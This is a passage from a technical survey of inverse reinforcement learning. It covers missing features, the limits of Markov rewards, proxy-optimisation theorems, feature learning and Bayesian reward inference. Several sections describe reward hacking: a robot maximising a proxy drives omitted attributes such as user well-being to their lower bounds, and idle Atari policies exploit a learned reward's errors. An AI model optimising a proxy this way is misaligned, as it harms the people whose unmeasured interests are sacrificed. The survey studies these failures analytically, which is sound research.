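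If the learner can get new features, for example through an extra sensor, the teacher can choose the one that reduces ρ the most. On 10 by 10 grids with a few very good or very bad regions, this rule usually picked one of those regions first. In another experiment, with 70 random features to choose from, the rule clearly beat random choice and did nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature. However, computing ρ requires the true weights, so a learner cannot use it to check its own features.

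### A missing feature can leave the expert looking optimal

If a missing feature always made the expert look suboptimal, a learner that assumes optimality could notice that something was wrong. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 seems to promise this. It states that whenever ρ is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express. (The zero reward is an obvious exception.)

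The proof assumes that the set of attainable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. On a smooth boundary, each point is optimal for only one direction of the weights, so losing any part of w\* moves the optimum to a different point. In a finite MDP, the set is a polytope, and each corner is optimal for a range of directions.

The original three-option example, with φ(C) = (0.6, 0.6), shows that the proposition can fail for a polytope. Suppose the true weights are proportional to (1, 0.2) and the learner sees only φ₁. The teaching risk is 0.2/√1.04 ≈ 0.196. With weights (1, 0.2), A is worth 9, C 6.48 and B 1.8, so the expert goes to A. The learner sees first-feature totals of 9 for A, 5.4 for C and 0 for B, so any positive weight on that feature also makes A the best option. The expert therefore looks perfectly rational to the learner, who has no reason to suspect a second feature.

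Haug and colleagues also prove that the learner can express some reward under which the expert's policy falls short of the optimum by at most D‖M‖ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. The bound holds even if the boundary is not smooth. Here the bound is about 2.5, and the actual shortfall is zero.

Feature matching is even less likely to reveal that the features are wrong, because the expert's own policy attains μ_E whatever the features are. Apart from sampling error, a match is always possible, so a successful match is no evidence that the features are right. If the learner's only feature were constant, every policy would match the expert exactly, and Abbeel and Ng's loop would stop immediately.

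### Detecting that something is missing

Low confidence in every available explanation is one possible sign of a wrong feature set. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a model in which the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp( −β θ·φ(τ) ),

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's total for each feature and θ contains cost weights, scaled to length 1. This is the maximum entropy model with w = −βθ, so β is the length of the reward weights and measures how consistently the person acts. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot infers θ and β together, and it raises a flag if the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ.

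The examples use a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The three features are the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. A simulated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table gave the correct θ and the highest β. A real person's less precise demonstration of the same preference gave the correct θ with a moderately high β. The last demonstration was a perfect one of keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the distance to the body is not among the features. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all θ, with the lowest values of β.

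The robot can respond by asking for clarification or by ignoring the demonstration. It ignores the demonstration automatically when β is zero. Every θ then makes the demonstration equally likely, so the robot's beliefs about θ do not change.

In the minimum-reward example, this test works at c = 0.5. The model's weight for C, exp(w·μ_C), is then the geometric mean of its weights for A and B. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the model can't give C a probability above 1/3 for any w. Even if the expert goes to C a hundred times in a row, the model's best fit is to give A, B and C equal probability, which is a good reason to suspect that the features can't express the expert's reward.

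At c = 0.4, the test fails. With negative weights on both features, the probability of C approaches 1 as β grows, so the robot assigns high confidence to the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something outside the robot's set of explanations while one of those explanations still fits the person's behaviour well. They expect this to happen more often as the set becomes more expressive, so adding features can make it harder to notice that one is missing.

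They propose more varied input as a remedy, because no single wrong explanation is likely to fit everything. Suppose the expert also chooses between A, B, C and the new option (0.9, 0.9), and picks the new one. If each choice occurs equally often, the best-fitting weights are about (0.34, 0.34), so β is about 0.47. These weights give the new option a probability of 81 per cent in the second choice, but give C only 21 per cent in the first. Repeating the same two choices more times does not raise β, even though the expert is perfectly consistent.

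A low β does not identify its cause, since a careless demonstrator or a feature that interacts with another can also produce one. The threshold for β therefore depends on how precise the designer expects people to be. Bobu and colleagues tested the approach only on motion planning with a few features.

### Optimising an incomplete set of attributes

A learner that matches the expert's visible features stops once its feature totals equal the expert's. A robot that instead infers weights for those features and maximises the resulting reward in a new setting keeps increasing the totals, sacrificing anything the features omit.

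*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a model in which a person's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lower bound. A robot maximises a proxy, a function that increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest. Theorem 1 states that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Otherwise, the robot could still increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

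One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and its proxy is the sum of the first two attributes. Utility starts at 16. If the system raises the first two attributes together and lowers the others only as much as the limit requires, utility rises to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). It then falls to about 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the proxy is highest. The true utility is itself a weighted sum of the attributes, so the loss comes entirely from the two attributes the proxy omits.

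Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that, for every u, the states that the resource limit allows (ignoring the lower bounds) and that are worth at least u to the person form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Then, for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person with at most u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

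Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining harm. He considers a person whose utility is x + y, for example happiness plus beauty, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither attribute below zero. The compactness condition holds, and a robot that maximises x alone ends near (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), with utility 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness therefore doesn't guarantee harm when the lower bounds are not very low. The condition also excludes any utility with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can be harmful in those cases too.

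Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest true utility keep some ignored attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the robot's final state then can't be one of the best. Actual Balance requires that some ignored attribute start above its lower bound and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound be worse than the starting state. The robot then leaves the person worse off than if it had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for any starting state, while Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Both conditions concern only the eventual outcome, not how soon the harm occurs.

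Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for ways to avoid the loss. If the robot keeps every ignored attribute fixed and its proxy equals the true utility with those attributes held at their current values, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from devoting a little more of the limited resource to it. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy with the first two is a good choice. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the robot should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy with the most sensitive attributes improves utility near the current state, as long as the robot does not waste resources.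 If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the others fixed, repeated updates lead to the best state.

Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a sense of whether they are improving or declining. This gives up any guarantee of reaching the best state and may not even improve things, since utility can fall immediately.

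A proxy reward can lead to bad outcomes even when it includes every attribute the person values. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than the person would. They prove that some such proxy leads to an outcome worth no more than η to the person exactly when some Pareto-optimal outcome is worth no more than η to the person. In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some of these proxies, it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem shows that harmful proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues leave open how likely training or inference is to produce one.

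## Preferences that no sum of per-step rewards can express

Adding features can make it possible to express a reward that the old features could not. But some preferences between policies cannot be expressed even when every state-action pair has its own feature, because a policy's value is still an expected sum of per-step rewards.

### Linear in the features and linear in the visits

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. For any Markov reward R,

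V(π) = Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all pairs,

where x is the policy's occupancy measure. There are no features in this formula. R could be a weighted sum, a table or a neural network, and the value would be linear in x in every case.

Linearity in x is easy to confuse with the assumption that R = w·φ. That assumption limits which rewards are available, but the limit disappears if each state-action pair has its own feature. Even then, the total reward is linear in the visits x, and no choice of features of the current state and action can change that.

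A person who needs both features in the same state has the reward min(φ₁, φ₂), which one extra feature can express. Suppose instead that a person cares about the smaller of the two feature *totals*, min(μ₁, μ₂). In the original three-option example, A and B are then worth 0 each, C is worth 5.4, and tossing a coin between A and B is worth 4.5. No Markov reward ranks the coin toss above both A and B, because

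V(coin toss) = ½V(A) + ½V(B),

which is at most the larger of the two. The same holds for every mixed policy.

An expert who wants A and B used equally often, and dislikes either alone, therefore has a preference that no reward expresses. A dispatcher who wants to split delivery vans evenly between two streets is an example. Any reward that makes the even split optimal also makes it optimal to send every van down the same street. A learner that infers a reward from the dispatcher's behaviour will conclude that the dispatcher is indifferent between the streets. A learner that matches feature expectations, with a separate feature for each street, will reproduce the split. (Maximum entropy policies are random as well, but only because the method commits to as little as possible.)

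### What a reward can always do

Any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward on state-action pairs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this with a reward of 0 for the policy's own action in each state and −1 for every other action. It also shows that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some reward only if it consists of every policy that sticks to a fixed list of allowed actions in each state, including policies that choose among those actions at random. So no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

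The 0 and −1 reward only restates the policy, and a small feature set may be unable to express that reward. It also gives every wrong action the same penalty, so it doesn't reproduce the expert's ranking of worse policies.

### Sets and orderings of policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through a reward. They consider three kinds of task:

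- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies;
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers only deterministic policies and proves that some tasks of each kind it studies (sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories) have no Markov reward. Its main example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent passes through both states, and the two acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking action 1 everywhere is also optimal, even though that policy is not acceptable.

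The same task fails as an ordering of two-step trajectories. Writing r(left, 1) for the reward of action 1 in the left state, the returns of the two acceptable trajectories add up to

r(left, 1) + γr(right, 2) + r(left, 2) + γr(right, 1).

The returns of the two unacceptable trajectories sum to the same four terms as those of the two acceptable ones, so the acceptable trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. For a similar reason, per-step rewards cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going left everywhere and going up everywhere are both optimal, so is going left in some cells and up in others.

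Abel and colleagues also give a linear program that finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it computes their occupancy measures and those of their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then looks for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and every neighbour a lower one, with the largest possible margin. Checking the neighbours is enough, because any other policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and the last unacceptable policy on the way is a neighbour.

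To estimate how many tasks are expressible, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, no reward could express some of the sets. The expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. It rose if those policies could differ in value, as long as each had a higher value than every policy outside the set.

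We can use the lists of allowed actions to check how small the share can be. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If every policy reaches every state, a reward can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in a single state. Each policy differs in a single state from 8 of the other 80, so 10 per cent of pairs meet this condition. For sets of three policies, the share is 108 in 85,320, or about 0.13 per cent. But nobody chooses tasks by drawing policies at random, so we can't infer from these figures how often no reward can express a task that someone cares about.

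### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the full ordering of policies, including poor ones. They argue that an algorithm will rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the policies the algorithm might find.

Suppose an ordering of policies depends only on the totals of k objectives, such as the k feature expectations. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ordering, then a weighted sum of the k objectives does too. For such preferences, a linear reward in the features is as expressive as a neural-network reward.

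The proof uses the fact that the value and the feature expectations are both linear in x. The ordering ties policies with equal feature expectations, so the reward must give them equal values. Starting from a policy that takes every action with positive probability, one can change x slightly in any direction that the flow constraints allow. Any such change that keeps the feature expectations fixed must also keep the value fixed. By linearity, the value is therefore a linear function of the feature expectations, plus a constant.

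This rules out ranking policies by their worst total, by the number of targets they meet, or by one total subject to a minimum on another, except in degenerate cases. It also rules out strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. In the three-option example, suppose the first feature has strict priority. Going to A with probability 0.61 and to B otherwise gives (5.49, 3.51), which should rank above C's (5.4, 5.4), and the same holds for any probability above 0.6. But a linear reward with any positive weight on the second feature ranks C higher once the probability is close enough to 0.6. If that weight is zero, C ties with the gamble at exactly 0.6, although C should rank higher because its second total is larger.

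The best policy under strict priority is to go to A, and weights of (1, 0.1) also make A optimal, so a learner that can find the optimum loses nothing by using a weighted sum. When policies are judged by the smaller of two totals and only A and B are available, the best policy is a coin toss between them, which no weighted sum ranks above both A and B.

Skalse and Abate also describe "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But if a bridge closes and cuts off more states, the list is wrong. No single reward works in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment doesn't affect how it ranks policies. This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring a reward, which is to use it in places the expert never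 visited.

### Equal averages and different risks

Two policies can have the same occupancy measure and very different spreads of return. In the earlier room example, with a reward of 1 for each step in the room, tossing a coin once at the start gives the same discounted visits as staying with probability 10/11 at every step. The average return is the same, but the spread is not:

| Policy | Average return | Standard deviation | Chance of a return of only 1 |
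|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss at the start | 5.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Stay with probability 10/11 each step | 5.5 | 2.8 | 9% |

A cautious person would prefer the second policy, but every Markov reward gives the two policies equal value. Feature matching cannot distinguish them either, because it guarantees only that averages match.

Economists usually model caution with a concave utility, under which each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. Someone with such a utility may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build this caution into the return by choosing a different Markov reward. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The theorem covers trajectories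 that may be impossible in a given environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each final state, a designer can transform the returns freely by changing the rewards at the ends. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the resulting reward would not carry over to another environment.

### Matching the whole distribution of returns

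In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) train a learner to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their tasks last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting.

A policy that depends only on the current state and time step may not be able to match the expert's distribution of returns. Even with H = 3, some experts have a return distribution that is at least 0.5 away from that of every such policy. Adding the reward collected so far to the policy's inputs is enough to make a match possible. If the learner takes each action as often as the expert does given the same state, time step and reward so far, its distribution of returns is exactly the expert's.

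The number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with H. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of θ, which keeps the number of totals at about H/θ and adds an error of at most Hθ. One of their algorithms simply counts the expert's actions in each situation. Another uses known transition probabilities and a linear program, and needs at most

(2H²/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

trajectories to come within ε with probability 1 − δ, however many states there are. For H = 5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 738.

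They compared these algorithms with two standard ones on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and H = 5, using experts whose actions depended on the past. The average distances from the expert's distribution were as follows:

| Trajectories | Counting | Linear program | Behaviour cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
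| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The standard methods stop improving because their policies ignore the past. When the experts ignored the past too, behaviour cloning did best. The experts were randomly generated, so the experiment supports the theory about policies but does not test whether people's demonstrations contain much information about risk.

These algorithms need to know the expert's reward, which is unknown in inverse reinforcement learning. Lazzati and Metelli extend them to an unknown reward from a known finite set, by tracking one running total for each candidate, and to rewards that are linear in known features. The linear case works in principle because the running totals of the k features determine the running reward under any weights w. A policy that matches the expert's actions given all k totals reproduces the joint distribution of those totals, and so the distribution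 of returns for every w. But if each of 15 totals is rounded to 100 levels, there can be 10³⁰ combinations for each state. For a completely unknown reward, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough when the transitions are known, but they have no practical algorithm.

### Adding history to the state

Many of these failures disappear if the state records more of the past. In the two-state example, we can split the right state according to the action taken in the left state, then reward the action that was not taken there. For "always move in the same direction", the state only needs to record the first direction. For a concave utility of the return, it needs to record the running total.

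In the most general version, the state contains the entire history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if u(h) is the utility of a history h, a reward equal to the increase in u at each step always adds up correctly. But with four actions there are more than a million action sequences of length ten, and the agent has to remember its whole history. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards. An inverse reinforcement learning method also has to guess which parts of the past the expert cares about, and needs features for them.

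Letting the reward depend on the whole history still cannot express the dispatcher's preference for an even split. Each van takes one street, so under any such reward the value of the even split is the average of the two streets' values. The value is now linear in the probabilities of whole histories, which is less restrictive than linearity in x but still rules out a strict preference for randomising.

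Penalising the variance of the return raises both issues. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the agent remembers the first reward, some per-step reward makes this policy optimal. But no per-step reward can reproduce the full ordering. A coin toss between a certain 0 and a certain 2 has a variance of 1, although each part has none, so its score is below the average of its parts, whereas an expected sum of rewards would equal that average.

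### Scoring the visits as a whole

Another option is to drop the sum and score the occupancy measure x with a function f(x). In *convex reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises a concave function of x or, equivalently, minimises a convex one. The dispatcher's preference becomes f(x) = −(x_A − x_B)², where x_A and x_B are the discounted visits to the two streets. The smaller of two feature totals is also concave in x.

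Skalse and Abate sketch a way to optimise a differentiable function U(μ₁, …, μₖ) by following its gradient. By the chain rule, a small change in the policy changes U, to first order, by as much as it changes the expected value of a linear reward with weights ∂U/∂μᵢ. These weights change with the policy, so there is no fixed reward to give an ordinary planner. A single run also can't be judged by itself, because U depends on averages over many runs. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which preferences this approach can express.

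Such preferences are hard to detect from demonstrations alone. If f is differentiable and the expert's x\* maximises it, the gradient of f at x\* is a Markov reward under which x\* is optimal. This reward therefore satisfies all the linear inequalities, and the expert looks like an ordinary reward maximiser. For the dispatcher, the gradient at the even split is zero, so this reward is the degenerate solution.

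One can also use several rewards and set a threshold for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterises it. In the two-state example, one reward could be given for action 1 and another for action 2, with a small positive threshold on each. Only the two acceptable deterministic policies meet both thresholds. The learner must then infer several rewards and their thresholds from the same demonstrations.

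### When a scalar reward is enough

The *reward hypothesis*, due to Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to find what this requires. They start from a person's preferences between probability distributions over finite histories and state five axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two distributions, if only to call them equally good.
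- Transitivity: someone who likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as S, likes P at least as much as S.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same chance of S does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if Q ranks between P and S, some gamble between P and S is exactly as good as Q.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1.

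The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility for each history. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five hold exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The discount may vary from step to step, so a fixed γ is a further restriction.

Each of the earlier examples violates one of the axioms. The dispatcher violates independence, which implies that if A is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as a coin toss between A and B. The dispatcher rejects this ranking. Strict priorities violate continuity. In the two-state task, action 2 on the right is better if action 1 was taken on the left and worse if action 2 was taken there. This violates temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier step can shrink a preference but cannot reverse it.

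This defense of scalar reward requires goals to satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward then cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy violates the completeness axiom, but a learner that fits a reward to their choices will still assign the two values relative weights.

People also violate the classical axioms in psychological experiments. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave is distinct from how they could express their goals. This reasonably defends writing goals as rewards, but inverse reinforcement learning must infer goals from behaviour alone.

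## Learned features and nonlinear rewards

When the right features are unknown, an algorithm can select them from a long list, learn them from data, or replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function. Methods that move further from a weighted sum of given features can express more rewards, but they are harder to fit, usually need more data, and produce rewards that are harder for a person to interpret.

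A more flexible reward function cannot make up for a missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) notes that a finite feature list limits which rewards a learner can find, whether the learner combines the features in a weighted sum or with a neural network.

### Selecting features from a list of candidates

In 2010 Levine, Popović and Koltun proposed a method that constructs features iteratively. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) point out that a designer still has to supply the basic components. Their method starts from the variables that describe the state and adds all their squares and pairwise products. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the four variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, so there are 4 + 10 = 14 candidate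 features.

When the candidate features include the state variables and their squares and products, feature matching compares the spread of the states as well as their averages. A car that always drives at 60 has the same average speed as one that spends half its time at 40 and half at 80, but their average squared speeds are 3,600 and 4,000. A policy that matches the expert on every candidate feature visits states with the same mean and covariance as the expert's.

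To shorten the list, Baimukashev and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability is a linear function of its feature totals. A feature that matters should therefore help to predict how probable each expert trajectory is. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the total of every candidate feature along each expert trajectory.
2. Estimate how common each state is in the expert's data, by placing a bell-shaped bump at every recorded state and averaging the bumps.
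3. Score each trajectory by adding up the logarithms of these estimates over its states.
4. For each candidate, measure how strongly its totals correlate with the scores, and keep the candidates with the strongest correlations.
5. Learn the weights of the remaining features by maximum entropy IRL, using a reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy for each new set of weights.

Step 4 is fast because it tests each candidate separately, but it can therefore rank two nearly identical features highly and miss features that matter only in combination. It can also discard a feature because the expert cares about it so much. For example, a careful driver has zero collisions on every trajectory, so the collision total is constant and cannot correlate with anything.

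Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with 100 or 200 expert trajectories for each. The average true rewards over ten test runs were as follows:

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
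| Automatic selection | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

CartPole's true reward is 1 for each step that the pole stays up. With only the state variables as features, any nonzero weight on the pole's angle rewards leaning further to one side, so no weights can make upright the best angle, and the pole fell after about eight steps. Using all 14 candidate features also worked badly, perhaps because of chance correlations. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing up to a given height as fast as possible, selecting features worked no better than using every candidate, and the arm took about 60 more steps than one trained on the true reward.

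Feature selection keeps most of the advantages of a linear reward. Once the features are fixed, the likelihood is still concave in the weights, and a person can interpret a weight, such as the one on the pole's squared angle.

### Features taught by a person

A person who notices that a robot lacks a feature may be able to teach the robot that feature directly. In the main example of *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot uses the confidence β described earlier to estimate how well its existing features explain the push. If β is too low, the robot asks for "feature traces" instead of demonstrations of the whole task.

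To give a trace, the person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. The feature should decrease all along the trace, so a trace of 20 states provides 190 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns a feature φ(s) between 0 and 1 by maximising the probability of these orderings under the model

P(s ranks above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

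The training data also include ties between the starting states of different traces and between their final states, which puts all the traces on a common scale. Ten traces of 20 states each give 1,900 ordered pairs and 90 ties.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. The robot spends less time near the laptop on the corrected path than on the planned one, so the reward weight on closeness drops below zero, and the robot plans a new path.

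This method keeps the reward linear and needs little data. The person chooses what the new feature means, and researchers can check the feature separately from the reward. In tests with a real robot arm and in a simulated user study, Bobu and colleagues found that their method needed less human input than a deep IRL method trained on demonstrations, and that its rewards generalised better.

However, the person has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it. Distance from an object is easy to demonstrate, but slowing down near an object may be harder. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. Bobu and colleagues therefore trained each feature on either positions or orientations, so a designer still had to decide which measurements were relevant.

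### Learned features with a linear last layer

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) learns all the features from data and keeps the reward linear in them. Its aim is to make Bayesian IRL practical for large problems. Bayesian IRL estimates the probabilities of many candidate rewards instead of choosing one, but the standard version has to find an optimal policy for each candidate. For an Atari video game, this takes more than ten hours per candidate on a graphics processor.

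Their method, Bayesian REX, uses demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better. First, a neural network learns 64 features from the demonstrations. Its training tasks include predicting the next state, working out which action led from one state to the next, and estimating how far apart in time two states are. The method then freezes the network and varies only the weights. If Φᵢ is the feature total of trajectory i, the model's probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

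exp(βw·Φⱼ) / (exp(βw·Φᵢ) + exp(βw·Φⱼ)).

The feature totals for each demonstration do not depend on w, so the computer calculates them once and stores them. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, computing the returns under a new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop tested 100,000 candidates against 66 rankings in about five minutes. Evaluating a policy under all the candidates also takes little computation, because it requires only one estimate of μ(π) and a dot product for each w.

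Brown and colleagues trained policies on the average of the sampled rewards, with the game's score hidden. They compared the results with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward to rankings:

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
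| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

The sampled weights can also help detect errors in the reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing keeps running until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. Its predicted value was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, although its actual score was zero. But the 5th percentile of its value across the sampled weights was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the other policy. This gap follows from the linear form of the reward. The idle policy collects features for about 34 times as many steps, so small differences in reward per step between the sampled weights become very large differences in total reward.

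The warning was less reliable in Breakout. A policy that scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, while an idle policy had one of 1.0. The demonstrations scored at most 32, so they contained little evidence about the states the better policy visited. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked trajectory from each policy, the better policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

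These percentiles measure uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. If the 64 learned features omit something that matters, every candidate reward omits it too. In small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations, standard Bayesian IRL clearly outperformed Bayesian REX.

### What carries over from demonstrations to comparisons

Much of the linear theory still applies when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. If someone always prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward, preferring j to i means that

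w·(Φⱼ − Φᵢ) ≥ 0,

which is a half-space, as it is for an optimal expert and a rival policy. In the original three-option example, preferring C to A and C to B gives the same constraints as watching the expert go to C. A third comparison can add information that the demonstration does not contain. If the person prefers A to B, then w₁ is at least w₂, which narrows the range of w₁/w₂ from between 2/3 and 3/2 to between 1 and 3/2.

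The log-likelihood is concave in w under the probabilistic model that Bayesian REX uses. As in maximum entropy IRL, the weights can grow without limit if some w gives the preferred trajectory a strictly higher total reward in every comparison, so learning requires a penalty on the weights or a fixed scale. The comparisons cannot determine the weights along a direction if all the compared trajectories have the same feature total in that direction. Adding a constant to the reward at every step affects only comparisons between trajectories of different lengths.

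The feature-matching guarantee does not carry over, because comparisons do not provide an expert's μ_E to match. The learner has to maximise the inferred reward instead, so it can exploit errors in that reward, as the idle Atari policies did, but it can also outperform every trajectory it has seen.

People can also compare individual features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) combines comparisons of whole objects, such as two mushrooms, with comparisons of one feature at a time. The feature comparisons help only if people have preferences about the features, and someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) learns additional nonlinear features, as well as the weights, from comparisons in a driving task.

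Some robots that learn from comparisons still use linear rewards. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) assumes a linear reward whose features can be designed by hand, learned, or extracted by a language model from a description of the task. Its method identifies features that earlier teaching left unclear and directs the person's attention to them when asking for comparisons.

### Reward models for individual people

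Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's comparisons to score responses. Most reward models treat all the raters as if they were one person. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, a single reward model that favours it disappoints the other 49 per cent. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each person h a separate set of weights:

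r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the response. A network learns the features φ from the comparisons of many raters. To adapt the model to someone new, the learner freezes φ and fits only w_h to a few of that person's comparisons. This is logistic regression, a convex problem.

A whole response counts as one step, so its feature total is φ(x, y). The average reward a language model earns from person h is therefore the dot product of w_h and the average features of its responses, as in V(π) = w·μ(π). Barreto and colleagues point out that existing methods for producing a policy from new weights could use w_h directly.

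A test of the model used a dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons and simulated users. Each user liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible users. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a version with 32 features predicted their preferences correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

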